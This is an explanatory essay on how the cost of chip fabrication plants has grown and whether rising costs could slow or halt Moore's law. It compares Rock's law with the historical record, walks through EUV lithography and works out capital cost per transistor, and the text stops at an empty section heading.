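# Rising chip factory costs and whether they could halt Moore's law and progress in computing

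## What a chip factory costs and how that cost has grown

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Fabs are among the most expensive things that private companies build. A new leading-edge fab, which uses the newest manufacturing technology in volume production, costs $25 billion to $35 billion including equipment, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026). Costs were far lower in 1968, when Moore co-founded the chipmaker Intel. In a talk published as *Keynote Transcript*, Moore (1997) recalled that the company's first $3 million paid for its laboratory, its factory, all the machines in them and the development of its first products.

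Over the decades between those two figures, the number of components on a chip doubled about every two years. This pattern, called Moore's law after Gordon Moore, is a large part of why computing became so cheap, but it also required increasingly expensive fabs. *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of Moore's Law* (Schaller, 1996) quotes a 1977 article in which Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, expected economics to limit miniaturization before physics did. Since the 1990s, a number of engineers and forecasters, including Moore, have argued that rising factory costs may end the improvement. How seriously to take them depends a good deal on how fast those costs have grown. The usual rule of thumb, that they double every four years, has been badly wrong since 1995.

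### How a fab makes chips

Making a chip is closer to printing than to assembly. Nobody places transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's work, one at a time. A blank wafer, now usually 300 mm across, goes into the fab, and the fab builds up hundreds of identical chips on it at once, layer by layer. Most layers go through roughly this cycle:

1. A machine deposits a thin film of insulator, metal or semiconductor over the whole wafer.
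2. Another machine coats the film with resist, a material that changes chemically where light strikes it.
3. A photolithography tool projects the pattern for that layer onto the resist, one patch of the wafer after another, from a master plate called a mask.
4. A developer washes away part of the resist and leaves the film bare in the shape of the pattern.
5. An etching tool removes the bare film, while the remaining resist protects the rest. The fab then strips the resist and starts on the next layer.

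In some cycles, the middle step is different: a machine fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts. The lowest layers form the transistors, and the upper layers form the wiring that connects them. Between layers, the fab often polishes the wafer flat, because a pattern cannot stay in focus on a bumpy surface. Moore told Gibbs in *Gordon E. Moore*, an interview for Scientific American, that adding wiring layers had been a struggle until polishing made it routine. One wafer in Moore's 1997 talk carried 265 Pentium processors, each with more than five million transistors.

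A speck of dust in the wrong place can ruin a chip, so fabs filter their air, keep people in sealed suits and move wafers on automated tracks. A fab's economics depend heavily on its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work.

### Photolithography and extreme ultraviolet light

Step 3 sets the limit on how small everything else can be. Light spreads as it passes through an opening, so a projected pattern blurs, and the blur grows with the wavelength. Engineers usually write the limit like this:

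smallest printable feature ≈ k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. The factor k stands for everything else engineers can tune, such as the lighting, the mask and the resist. For closely packed lines in a single exposure, k cannot fall below 0.25.

Once k is near its floor, a chipmaker has few ways left to print finer lines. It can shorten the wavelength, widen the aperture, or expose the wafer more than once. For repeated exposure, it splits a dense pattern over two masks, each with its lines twice as far apart, and prints the second set of lines into the gaps left by the first. The industry relied on this method for years with 193 nm ultraviolet light. But each extra exposure requires another round of coating, exposing and etching, so the chipmaker has to buy more machines. The two patterns also have to line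 up to within a few nanometres.

The newest tools take the other route and use extreme ultraviolet light, or EUV, at a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Moore described why this would be hard in his interview with Gibbs, when EUV was still a research project. Nothing is transparent at that wavelength, so the tool has to steer the light with mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has around 80 thin coatings and still reflects only about 70 percent of the light that reaches it, so less than 3 percent is left after ten reflections. The mask also has to be a mirror, and the light has to travel through a vacuum because air absorbs EUV.

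All of this now works in volume production. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, standard EUV machines from the Dutch company ASML have a numerical aperture of 0.33 and print 13 nm features in one exposure. The formula then gives a k of about 0.32. ASML's newer "high-NA" machines raise the aperture to 0.55, which reduces the smallest feature to about 8 nm if k stays the same. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* reported in July 2026 that Intel had begun using high-NA machines in high-volume manufacturing for certain layers of some of its laptop processors.

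Names such as "3 nm" and "2 nm" are labels for successive process generations (the steps in which manufacturing technology advances), not measurements of any of these features.

### Moore's law as Moore stated it

Moore's law was originally about cost, though people often remember it as a statement about how many transistors fit on a chip or how fast computers get. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) started from a trade-off. Putting more components on one piece of silicon lowers the cost of each, almost in proportion, because they share the same silicon and package. With too many components, however, the yield (the share of chips that work) drops, and the cost of the failed chips has to be spread over the working ones. If a chip costs C to make, holds n components and works with probability Y, then each working component costs C ÷ (n × Y). As n rises, Y falls,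 and the cost per working component is lowest at some intermediate n.

Critics thought yield would collapse after only a few components were added to a circuit. Moore (2006) recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* that the industry was then making single transistors at yields of 10 to 20 percent. The critics raised 0.2 to the eighth power to get the yield of an eight-transistor circuit, which gave fewer than three working circuits in a million. They were wrong. By 1965, Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per circuit, a number that had been doubling every year. He expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much to make as in 1965, and 65,000 in 1975.

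The 1965 law concerns the chip complexity at which each component is cheapest, not the most complex chip that anyone could build at any price. If factories became so expensive that this complexity stopped rising, Moore's law in its original sense would be over, even if engineers could still make smaller transistors.

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, estimated that chip complexity had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, a combined factor of 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer layouts that wasted less silicon. Moore thought better layouts could contribute at most another factor of four, because the densest memory designs had almost no empty space left. Growth would then depend on chip size and line width, and he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two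 years by the end of the decade.

The slowdown came sooner than Moore had forecast. In a later talk, *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) explained that he had predicted a later date because he knew of a new kind of Intel memory chip that he expected to keep the old pace going. Those chips lost data to stray radiation from their own packaging, and Intel never sold them. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* traces the popular figure of 18 months to Moore's Intel colleague Dave House, who was estimating the growth of computer performance.

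### Rock's law and its two versions

The companion claim about cost is called Rock's law, after Arthur Rock, the venture capitalist who raised Intel's first money and chaired its board. It has two versions, which people tend to treat as one. The first is about equipment. The catalogue entry for *An evening with legendary venture capitalist Arthur Rock* (Rock and Markoff, 2007), a recorded conversation at the Computer History Museum, credits Rock with the claim that "the cost of capital equipment to build semiconductors will double every four years." *5 Commandments* (Ross, 2003) also describes the cost of semiconductor tools as doubling. In the second version, which the economics blog Conversable Economist repeats, the cost of the whole fab doubles every four years.

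The origin of Rock's law is unclear. According to Conversable Economist, Moore stated it at about the time of his 1965 article and credited it to Rock, an Intel board member. That cannot be quite right, because Intel did not exist until 1968. In the 1990s writers also called it "Moore's second law", a name Schaller takes from a 1995 article by Ross. By then Moore was calling the rising cost of equipment "another exponential".

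The two versions can diverge because a fab's price depends on how many tools it holds as well as what each one costs. A company can double the price of its fab by building it twice as big. The number of tools depends on how many wafers a week the owner wants, how many layers each wafer needs and how fast each tool works.

### What the money buys

Most of the money goes on equipment. The consultancy Integrated Circuit Engineering estimated that equipment made up 80 percent of the cost of a new fab in 1996, with construction and other improvements making up the rest, according to the engineering site EmbeddedRelated. At that split, a $25 billion fab would need $20 billion for equipment and $5 billion for everything else. The proportions may well have shifted in thirty years, so this is only a rough guide.

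Companies also write off the tools faster than the building, typically over four or five years rather than ten or fifteen. A new fab therefore has to earn back most of its cost quickly, whether or not it is running at full capacity.

Photolithography tools are the most expensive machines in the building. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC* gives the following prices for successive EUV machines:

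- early production models: about €100 million to €120 million ($115 million to $137 million)
- later models, up to the one that ASML introduced around 2021: about €140 million to €170 million ($160 million to $195 million)
- high-NA machines: more than €350 million ($400 million)

Published prices for the current standard model, which began shipping in 2024, vary a little. One Tom's Hardware article puts the price at roughly $180 million, while another, *ASML looks to increase prices of its Low-NA EUV tools*, gives a starting price of $195 million for the more advanced machines. These are press estimates, but large customers' actual prices are private.

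Even at such prices, EUV is probably the smaller part of the tool bill. Ten standard machines at $195 million each cost about $2 billion, a tenth of the $20 billion in the example above, and ten high-NA machines cost about $4 billion. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* gives ASML's worldwide sales of EUV systems in 2025 as €11.6 billion ($13.8 billion), well below the price of one leading-edge fab. The rest of the tool bill is for older photolithography machines, which still print the coarser layers, and equipment for depositing, etching, polishing, implanting and inspecting.

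### The record from 1966 to 2026

No single source tracks the cost of a fab over the whole period using one definition, so the figures below come from several sources. Only Moore's figures for 1995 and 1997 include a wafer capacity.

| Year | Fab | Cost | Dollars | Capacity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | A new fab | $14 million | 1995 | not given | Schaller |
| 1968 | Intel's first plant and laboratory | within $3 million | nominal | not given | Moore |
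| 1995 | A new fab | $1.5 billion | 1995 | not given | Schaller |
| 1995 | Fabs under construction | over $2 billion | nominal | about 5,000 wafers a week | Moore |
| 1997 | A fab for 0.25-micron chips | $2 billion to $2.5 billion | nominal | 10,000 wafers a week | Moore |
| 1998 | Several new fabs | about $1.5 billion | nominal | not given | EmbeddedRelated |
| 2018 | TSMC's 3 nm fab in Tainan, Taiwan | $19.45 billion | nominal | not given | EmbeddedRelated |
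| 2026 | A 2 nm fab | $25 billion to $35 billion | nominal | not given | TechSpot |

Moore's cost figures from 1995 and 1997 are hard to reconcile. In 1995 he said plants cost more than $2 billion and considered about 5,000 wafers a week a reasonable size. Two years later he estimated that a plant of that size, for the same 0.25-micron generation, would cost only $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion, and added that Intel would typically build one twice as large. Perhaps the estimate had fallen, or the $2 billion plants of 1995 were the larger kind. Either way, the quoted cost of a plant could differ by a factor of nearly two for the same manufacturing technology.

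### Testing Rock's law

Rock's law fits the first thirty years well. The cost of a fab rose 107-fold, from $14 million in 1966 to $1.5 billion in 1995. That is 6.7 doublings in 29 years, or one every 4.3 years. Schaller gives both figures in 1995 dollars, so none of the rise is due to inflation. EmbeddedRelated also cites a 1997 estimate that the cost of a leading-edge fab was rising by 20 percent a year, which doubles it every 3.8 years.

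Rock's law, which holds that the cost of a chip factory, or fab, doubles every four years, now overestimates costs. Doubling Moore's 1995 figure of $2 billion every four years gives $512 billion for a single fab by 2027. That is almost twice the $265 billion that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, has pledged for its entire complex in Arizona. If a leading fab costs $25 billion in 2026, the cost has risen 12.5-fold in 31 years. It has therefore doubled about every eight and a half years, growing by about 8.5 percent a year, compared with about 19 percent under Rock's law.

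The doubling time depends on which figures are compared. Using TechSpot's upper figure of $35 billion shortens it to seven and a half years, and starting from the $1.5 billion fabs of 1998 instead shortens it to between six and seven. No reasonable pair of figures in the table gives a doubling every four years from the 1990s to 2026. These figures are also in nominal dollars, and US consumer prices have somewhat more than doubled since 1995. Adjusted for inflation, the doubling time from Moore's $2 billion to $25 billion is about twelve years.

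Growth seems not to have slowed evenly, though there are few data points. EmbeddedRelated calculates that costs rose 13.7 percent a year between the fabs of 1998 and TSMC's 3 nm fab in Tainan in 2018, doubling every 5.4 years. Had Rock's law held from 2018 onwards, the Tainan fab's successor in 2026 would cost about $78 billion, two to three times the current estimate. An older forecast was also too high. Schaller extrapolated the 1996 trend to a $10 billion fab by 2005, in 1995 dollars. The first fab in the table to pass that mark is the Tainan fab, at around $12 billion in 1995 dollars, thirteen years later than forecast.

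The version of the law about tools has a similar history, except that tool prices at first rose faster than it predicted. In his 1995 talk, Moore said that a typical piece of equipment cost about $12,000 in 1968 and that he expected a production tool to cost $12 million within a couple of years. That is a thousandfold rise in about 29 years, or a doubling every 2.9 years. From $12 million in 1997 to $400 million for a high-NA machine in 2026, the doubling time is nearly six years, and for a standard EUV machine it is about seven. On these rough numbers, tool prices are still rising a little faster than fab prices, but much more slowly than they once did.

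TSMC's announcements provide a partial check on the 2026 figure of $25 billion to $35 billion. In July 2026 the company added $100 billion to the $165 billion it had already pledged for Arizona. TechSpot reports that the new money should pay for about four more plants, or $25 billion each, and that the site could end up with ten fabs and two packaging plants, which mount finished chips for use. The full $265 billion works out to $26.5 billion each for ten fabs, or $22 billion each for all twelve plants. These averages fit the bottom of the range better than the top. However, TechSpot describes the four additional plants as fabs in one place and as including packaging plants in another. If two of the four are for packaging, the new fabs cost considerably more than $25 billion each.

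Capacity is the bigger uncertainty. TechSpot doesn't say how many wafers a fab in its price range would process, while Moore's figures were for fabs processing 5,000 or 10,000 wafers a week, each 200 mm across. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area, so a fab that processes the same number of them produces more than twice as much silicon. If fabs in 2026 also process more wafers per week, the cost of a given amount of capacity has grown even more slowly relative to the price of a fab.

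## The case that factory costs will stop progress

Fabs don't have to double in price every four years for cost to become a limit. Their price only has to grow faster than the world economy for long enough. In its strongest form the argument runs like this:

1. Each process generation needs a more expensive fab, and the price rises by a roughly constant percentage a year.
2. Chipmakers pay for fabs out of revenue, or borrow against revenue they expect.
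3. Revenue can't outgrow the world economy for long, because chips can only ever be a fraction of what the world buys.
4. Investment in fabs must therefore slow to about the growth rate of the world economy.
5. If new process generations depend on ever-larger investment, they then arrive more slowly or stop arriving.

A little algebra shows how much slack there is. Let W be gross world product (the sum of all countries' gross domestic products), s the share of it that buyers spend on chips, and c the industry's capital intensity, which is capital expenditure divided by revenue. If a fab costs F and all the capital goes on leading-edge fabs, then:

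fabs the industry can afford each year = c × s × W ÷ F

When F grows faster than W, this number falls unless c or s rises, and both have limits. Capital intensity is already high. TSMC typically spends 30 to 50 percent of its revenue on buildings and equipment, according to Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors: Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025). If fabs double in price every four years and the world economy doubles every 25, the price of a fab relative to world output doubles every 4.8 years. Doubling capital intensity would therefore offset less than five years of this increase, and a tenfold rise in the share of world output spent on chips would offset about 16 years.

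The fifth step covers three different outcomes: progress could stop, slow to whatever pace the money allows, or continue at the old pace while fewer and fewer firms make leading-edge chips. People who write about fab costs often conflate these, but Moore's law would still hold if only one chipmaker survived and it kept doubling the number of components on a chip every two years.

### Moore's 1995 speech

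Moore made the argument in 1995 to the people who would have to build the tools, at a lithography conference of SPIE, the optics society. He said that he had learned not to predict insurmountable technical roadblocks, and that cost had come to worry him most.

He began with the machines, whose price was rising a thousandfold, from $12,000 in 1968 to a projected $12 million. The newer machines processed no more wafers an hour than the old ones, but the wafers were eight inches across instead of two, which gave them 16 times the area. The machine cost per unit of wafer area had therefore gone up about 60-fold.

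Newer chips also needed more layers, so a plant needed more of these tools for the same output. Plants were already starting to cost more than $2 billion, and Moore expected work on the first $3 billion plant to start by 1998. His chart of tool prices stopped at the 0.18-micron generation because he did not trust extrapolation beyond that point.

Until then, chipmakers had absorbed rising costs by raising yields and keeping their machines busier, but Moore thought there was little left to gain from either. Capital costs were rising "far faster than revenue", and revenue could not keep growing at the same rate. The industry had been about 0.1 percent of gross world product in 1986. On the same trend, it would be 1 percent by about 2005, 10 percent by about 2025 and the entire world economy by the middle of the century. Moore showed this extrapolation because it was absurd. He said he would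 be surprised if the industry's share went much over 1 percent, and that even the car industry had never come close to that.

Because costs were growing exponentially and revenue could not keep up, Moore concluded that "the rate of technological progress is going to be controlled from financial realities." He thought this was at least as big a problem as the engineering challenge of reaching 0.1 micron, and asked his audience to make new technology affordable as well as functional. He said the industry would not be able to go as fast as it would like, but did not say progress would halt.

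He was right that revenue growth would slow. A 2003 report by Lieberman, quoted in Gwern Branwen's essay *Slowing Moore's Law*, put the industry's revenue growth at 16 percent a year from the early 1960s to about 1994 and about 8 percent after that. But chipmakers later paid for fabs more than ten times as expensive as the ones that worried him, so the limit was at least much further off than he suggested in his speech.

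### When one fab would cost as much as the world produces

A more recent version of the argument puts a date on the collision. It comes from a reader's reply to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong about a forecast that relied on computing continuing to get cheaper. The reader, who works in the chip industry, started from TSMC's Fab 18, which cost $17 billion and began operating in 2020, when the world economy was about $85 trillion. Fab costs double every four years in this calculation and the world economy doubles every 25. After t years, in billions of dollars:

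cost of a fab = 17 × 2^(t/4)

world output = 85,000 × 2^(t/25)

Dividing the first by the second gives the price of one fab as a share of a year's world output:

share = 0.0002 × 2^(0.21t)

The exponent 0.21 is 1/4 minus 1/25. The share starts at 0.02 percent, and the time it takes to reach any other level is:

t = log₂(share ÷ 0.0002) ÷ 0.21

The share has to grow 5,000-fold before one fab costs as much as the whole of world output. That takes 12.3 doublings, or 58.5 years, ending in about 2079 ("~2080" in the comment). The share reaches 1 percent after only a 50-fold rise, in about 2047, when the fab would cost $1.8 trillion in an economy of $179 trillion.

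The commenter calls 2080, when a fab would cost as much as the whole world produces, an upper bound, since the trend has to break well before then. Anyone who extrapolates Moore's law for decades, the commenter argues, has to explain why Rock's law would not hold under the same assumptions. The commenter also estimates that to keep fabs at a constant share of the economy, their cost would have to double every 25 years instead of every four, a slowdown by a factor of about six. If rising fab spending had caused computation per dollar to double every 3.5 years, that doubling would then take about twenty years. This is again a claim that progress slows, and it depends on the uncertain assumption that fab spending caused the earlier gains.

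The dates depend heavily on how fast fab costs grow. The same commenter mentions a McKinsey estimate of 13 percent a year for 2001 to 2014, which doubles the cost about every 5.5 years. Since 1995, costs have grown even more slowly, doubling every 8.5 years, or about every twelve after inflation. The table starts from the same $17 billion fab and changes only the doubling time. It includes a case in which the industry has to build ten such fabs at once, a reasonable number given that TSMC may put ten on one site in Arizona.

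| Fab cost doubles every | Basis | Ten fabs cost 1% of world output | One fab costs 1% | One fab costs 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Rock's law | 2031 | 2047 | 2079 |
| 5.5 years | McKinsey, 2001 to 2014 | 2036 | 2060 | 2107 |
| 8.5 years | 1995 to 2026, nominal dollars | 2050 | 2093 | 2178 |
| 12 years | 1995 to 2026, after inflation | 2074 | 2150 | 2304 |

The last row is probably the fairest summary of the recent record. The 25-year doubling time for the world economy comes from an OECD projection of about 3 percent annual growth after inflation, so the fab costs compared with it should also be adjusted for inflation. The first row already looks wrong, because fab prices have risen much more slowly than Rock's law predicts.

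Even in the slowest row, factory costs eventually overtake the economy, because any cost that doubles in less than 25 years will outgrow an economy that doubles in 25. But a limit that arrives in 2150 is of little use for forecasting computing over the next few decades. The calculation also overstates the burden, because it compares a single year's economic output with the price of a factory that takes years to build and lasts for years more.

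*Moore's Law*, a teaching page by Kiel University, makes the same case with different data. It extrapolates the cost of developing chips and compares it with the gross national product of sizeable countries.

### Why chipmakers can't just build smaller fabs

In the discussion under *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, another reader suggested that companies that can't afford a trillion-dollar fab could build a cheaper one that makes fewer chips. Fabs have become more productive as they have become more expensive, the reader pointed out, so the cost of each chip has stayed fairly steady. The smaller fabs would be somewhat less efficient, and transistors would keep shrinking, though more slowly than Moore's law requires.

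The commenter from the chip industry replied that fabs are already about the size that gives the most output per dollar, and that smaller ones produce substantially less per dollar. Suppose that in one decade the world can afford two fabs, each with an output of X. In the next decade, a fab makes 100 times as much but costs so much more that the world can afford only 0.02 of one. Total output would still be 2X, except that nobody can build 0.02 of a fab. A company might be able to design a smaller fab for a fiftieth of the price, but it would get much less than a fiftieth of the output.

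EUV machines limit how small a fab can be. Each machine makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, and the pulse has to be powerful enough to turn the tin into plasma. With a weaker laser, the machine would make no EUV light and print no wafers at all, rather than print them more slowly. A leading fab had about ten of these machines when the comment appeared, so an owner could build one a tenth of that size by buying a single machine, but no smaller.

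The other tools cause problems before that point. Suppose one type of machine processes 100 wafers an hour and the next machine in line processes 30. A fab with one of each processes 30 an hour, and the first machine is idle 70 percent of the time. With three of the first and ten of the second, the fab processes 300 an hour and no machine is idle. A real fab has to balance hundreds of steps, which is why Moore estimated the cost of a "reasonably balanced" plant that processes 5,000 wafers a week and not the smallest one that would work.

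The owner pays for a fab's machines up front, so leaving them idle greatly raises the cost of each wafer. A $25 billion fab might have $20 billion of equipment, which the owner writes off over five years at $4 billion a year. If the fab processes 10,000 wafers a week, the equipment adds about $7,700 to the cost of each wafer. At half that rate, it adds about $15,400. "The most expensive thing on the planet is a half-empty fab," Brian Krzanich, then head of manufacturing at Intel, told MIT Technology Review for *The High Cost of Upholding Moore's Law* (2010).

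Toolmakers face the same problem. The commenter, citing ASML's accounts, says the company sold 42 EUV machines in 2021 for about €6.3 billion, or €150 million each. If chipmakers' budgets for these machines stayed flat while the price kept doubling, five doublings would cut sales to about one machine a year. ASML could hardly maintain a supply chain at that volume, let alone develop a successor.

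Making chips in large numbers also helps engineers learn why they fail, and engineers use that knowledge to raise yields and design the next process. The commenter therefore argued that smaller fabs would slow the improvement in transistor density as well as raise costs. The other reader accepted this, and they agreed that the important question is how much efficiency a company loses by building a fab below the ideal size. Neither could quantify the loss. The commenter said that most of the data are proprietary and that fab economics was close to, but not quite, their own field.

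Branwen reaches a similar view from the history of manufacturing. In about 60 technologies for which researchers have collected data, costs fall as producers gain experience. A company that splits its production among small fabs loses some of that advantage. Moving to a low-wage country wouldn't save it much, since labour was less than 10 percent of costs in American fabs that used 300 mm wafers. Branwen concludes that chipmakers will keep concentrating production for as long as they can, and that any move to smaller plants would raise prices and slow development.

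Another possible way around rising factory costs, also discussed on LessWrong, is to stack transistors in layers and so get more of them from each wafer. The commenter objected that every extra layer takes the wafer through the machines again. A fab that can perform a million passes a year can make 100,000 chips that need ten passes each, or far fewer chips with many layers. Extra passes also lower yield. If each pass has a 1 percent chance of ruining the chip, about 90 percent of chips survive ten passes and only 37 percent survive a hundred. Even flash memory, whose regular structure makes it the easiest kind of chip to stack, needs more processing steps for more layers.

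Because the industry cannot build part of a fab, a gradual shortage of money could stop construction suddenly. If its budget falls from the price of 1.2 new fabs to the price of 0.8, it goes from building one to building none until it has saved for longer. However, this only matters once the whole industry's budget is close to the price of a single efficient fab, which is a long way off, since TSMC alone is planning several at a time.

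### Fewer firms

The departure of firms from the leading edge is the best documented of the three outcomes. *Slowing Moore's Law* reproduces a 2012 count of 20 manufacturers at the 130 nm generation and only five at 22 or 20 nm. Around that time, Intel argued that a company needed about $9 billion in annual revenue to justify building new fabs.

Concentration partly offsets rising fab costs, because each surviving firm has more revenue. If 20 equal firms merge into five equal firms and total revenue stays the same, each has four times as much as before and can cover two doublings in the price of a fab. Going from 20 firms to one covers about 4.3 doublings, which would take 17 years under Rock's law and almost 37 years at the slower rate since 1995. After that, no further mergers would be possible. The falling number of chipmakers therefore does not show that progress has slowed, but it does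 leave fewer mergers to offset future cost increases.

### One firm's decision

With so few firms left, one major company could end Moore's law by deciding not to invest. Robert Colwell, who ran the microelectronics office of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, made this case in 2013 in Scientific American's *End of Moore's Law*. Intel spends billions on a new generation of chips because it expects to earn back much more. If it came to doubt those profits, it might not invest. The companies that make the most expensive tools would then lose a major customer, and they would not invest in the next generation of tools either.

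By this argument, doubt about the profits from the next generation could end progress while the industry was still rich, even if a fab never cost a large share of world output. Colwell also thought that engineers were paying too much attention to physics and too little to economics. They had overcome so many physical obstacles that they had become overconfident, when the industry had to succeed at "the physics AND the economics".

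His dates were wrong, since chipmakers are now building fabs for 2 nm. For defence planning he treated 7 nm, in 2020, as the last generation, though he expected the industry to push on to 5 nm and thought Moore's law would end in 2022 at the earliest. An earlier forecast failed in the same way. In 2009 Len Jelinek of the research firm iSuppli predicted that below about 20 nm, tools would cost too much for chipmakers to recover the money through volume production, as reported in Evertiq's *Is Moore's Law becoming academic?* (2009). The latest analyst to declare Moore's law dead, Hutcheson (2025), argues instead in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* that the cost of a given area of wafer is now rising faster than transistor density.

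These failures suggest that forecasters can't reliably predict when customers will stop paying. They don't refute Colwell's mechanism, because the major chipmakers never all lost confidence at the same time. But his claim that one company's refusal would be enough looks too strong as long as its rivals keep buying tools, though it becomes more plausible with each firm that drops out.

### Slower progress

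Rupp and Selberherr (2010), in *The Economic Limit to Moore's Law*, expected costs to slow the growth of transistor counts some years before physical limits stopped it. In their model, the cost of a fab grows at its historical rate until it reaches a fixed fraction of gross world product. After that, it grows only as fast as the world economy, and the growth of transistor counts slows too. In a 2011 paper with the same title, which Branwen quotes, they calculated that this slowdown would begin in 2015 if the ceiling were 0.01 percent of world output, and in about 2025 if it were 0.03 percent. If companies pooled their money to build large fabs, transistor counts could reach physical limits before costs slowed their growth. Fab costs have already exceeded the lower ceiling, since TSMC's $17 billion fab cost 0.02 percent of world output in 2020.

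All of this assumes that progress depends on rising investment, and the best evidence for that comes from research spending. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues added up the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided the total by the average income of male graduates to estimate how many researchers the money could hire. This measure of effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing at about 35 percent a year. Progress per researcher therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year. Other ways of counting the industry's research gave factors between 8 and 26.

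The economists attribute the 18-fold rise in research effort to demand for better chips, which made the research worth paying for, rather than to an industry reaching its limits. They measured how quickly research gets harder as technology advances, using a number β that is zero if it gets no harder. For chips β is 0.2, the lowest of any case for which they estimated a decline in research productivity, compared with 3.4 for the US economy as a whole. The 18-fold figure also doesn't separate the effects of cost from those of physics. *Below the Surface* (2026) points out that physical limits and growing costs both affect Moore's law and are hard to disentangle.

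The value of β allows a rough estimate of how fast transistor counts would grow if research spending levelled off. In the model that Bloom and colleagues use, the long-run growth rate of transistor counts equals the growth rate of research effort divided by β. With β at 0.2, research effort that grows 7 percent a year supports 35 percent annual growth in transistor counts, which is a doubling every two years. If the industry could only hold its research spending at a constant share of world output, the number of researchers it could hire would grow only as fast as the workforce, because wages rise with output. If the workforce grew 1 percent a year, transistor counts would eventually grow 5 percent a year and double every 14 years.

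Progress would continue even if research effort stopped growing altogether. Transistor counts would then follow this path, starting from today's level and growth rate:

transistor count after t years = today's count × (1 + 0.07t)⁵

The first doubling would still take about two years, but the tenth would take more than seven, and all ten would take 43 years instead of 20. These figures are for research budgets. A shortage of money for fabs might slow progress more, because a company can't buy part of an EUV machine the way it can hire fewer researchers.

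## The case that the price of a factory is the wrong measure

*Slowing Moore's Law* reproduces a 2003 passage from the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in which Ross argued that a fab costing twice as much as the one before it is no burden if it makes three times as many transistors. He called the focus on price "wrongheaded" because what matters is the value of a fab's output. A $100 billion fab would make economic sense if its transistors were cheap enough to undercut those of a $10 billion competitor. His one condition was that somebody, perhaps a coalition of companies or even of continents, had to raise the money.

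The long-run record supports his view. The industry site SemiWiki notes that the four transistors in a 1954 radio cost $2.50 each, or about $29 in 2024 dollars. A recent AMD processor sells for $650 and contains 9.9 billion transistors, about 15 million for a dollar. The price of a fab rose from about $4 million around 1970 to $10 billion or $20 billion, a several hundredfold increase after inflation, while the price of a transistor fell by a factor of hundreds of millions. But investors can't tell from this seventy-year record whether the next fab will be worth its price.

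### The evidence in 2003

Ross wrote that under Rock's law, a fab should have cost $5 billion by the late 1990s and $10 billion by 2003. The market research firm VLSI Research put the actual cost at $2 billion, the same as in the late 1990s. That may be a little low, since the investor Steve Jurvetson gave a figure of $3 billion in 2004, but either figure is less than a third of the $10 billion the law implied.

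Dan Hutcheson, who ran VLSI Research, told Ross that fabs had raised their yields in the 1980s and their throughput in the 1990s. A fab processed about 20 wafers an hour in the early 1990s and 40 to 50 by 2003.

Semiconductor Digest's *Using learning curve theory to redefine Moore's Law* (2003) gives figures for both gains. Leading-edge products often had yields of 20 to 40 percent in the 1970s, compared with 80 to 90 percent in the 1990s. A photolithography tool cost $500,000 in 1980 and could process 40 four-inch wafers an hour. By 2003 a tool cost more than $10 million but could process 90 wafers an hour, each 300 mm across. The price had risen about 20-fold, and so had the area of silicon the tool could process in an hour. When Moore warned about the cost of these machines in 1995, he had not expected them to become so much faster.

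Hutcheson himself had helped start the worry. In *Moore's Law and the race to the bottom*, Hutcheson (2006) recalled that his firm published a chart in the 1980s showing fab costs doubling every two process generations, and that a Siemens executive named the trend "Hutcheson's Law". In *Technology and Economics in the Semiconductor Industry*, Hutcheson (1996) and his father Jerry suggested that runaway growth might soon end. In *Idealog 18*, Pountain (1996) read the article as a warning that chips might soon stop getting cheaper.

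### Capital cost per transistor

To compare two fabs of different prices, divide each price by everything the fab will make before its equipment wears out or becomes obsolete:

capital cost per transistor = fab cost ÷ (years of use × wafers per year × working transistors per wafer)

A $20 billion fab that processes 50,000 wafers a month for five years makes 3 million wafers, so each one carries $6,667 of capital cost. If a wafer holds 8 trillion working transistors, the capital cost is 83 cents per billion transistors.

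Now suppose that the next fab costs 40 percent more, or $28 billion, and processes wafers at the same rate. Each wafer then carries $9,333. What happens next depends on density:

- If density doubles, the capital cost falls to 58 cents per billion transistors, a drop of 30 percent.
- If density rises by only 20 percent, the capital cost rises to 97 cents, an increase of about 17 percent.

In general, let F be the new fab's cost as a multiple of the old one's, W its lifetime output of wafers as a multiple, and T the working transistors on each wafer as a multiple. Then:

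new capital cost per transistor ÷ old = F ÷ (W × T)

The capital cost per transistor falls when a fab's output of working transistors grows by a larger factor than its price. To lower that cost, Ross's $100 billion fab has to make more than ten times as many working transistors as the $10 billion one. If it only processes ten times as many wafers, with the same number of working transistors on each, it is equivalent to ten of the smaller fabs on one site, and the capital cost per transistor stays the same.

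The formula also shows that Rock's law and Moore's law are compatible. A cost that doubles every four years rises by 41 percent in two years. If density doubles in those two years, the capital cost per transistor still falls by 29 percent. On this measure, fab costs could follow Rock's law indefinitely without making transistors more expensive, as long as density kept doubling every two years.

However, buyers may need the price to fall. Hutcheson reports in *Moore's Law 101* that Moore told the industry's first roadmap meeting that growth would not suffer if the cost per function fell by at least 30 percent with each doubling of transistors. The cost of a given area of silicon can then rise by 40 percent per generation, because 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. If density rises by only 20 percent, the same target requires the cost of that area to fall by 16 percent, because 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84. Smaller density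 gains therefore quickly eliminate the room for more expensive fabs.

### What Hutcheson's figures show

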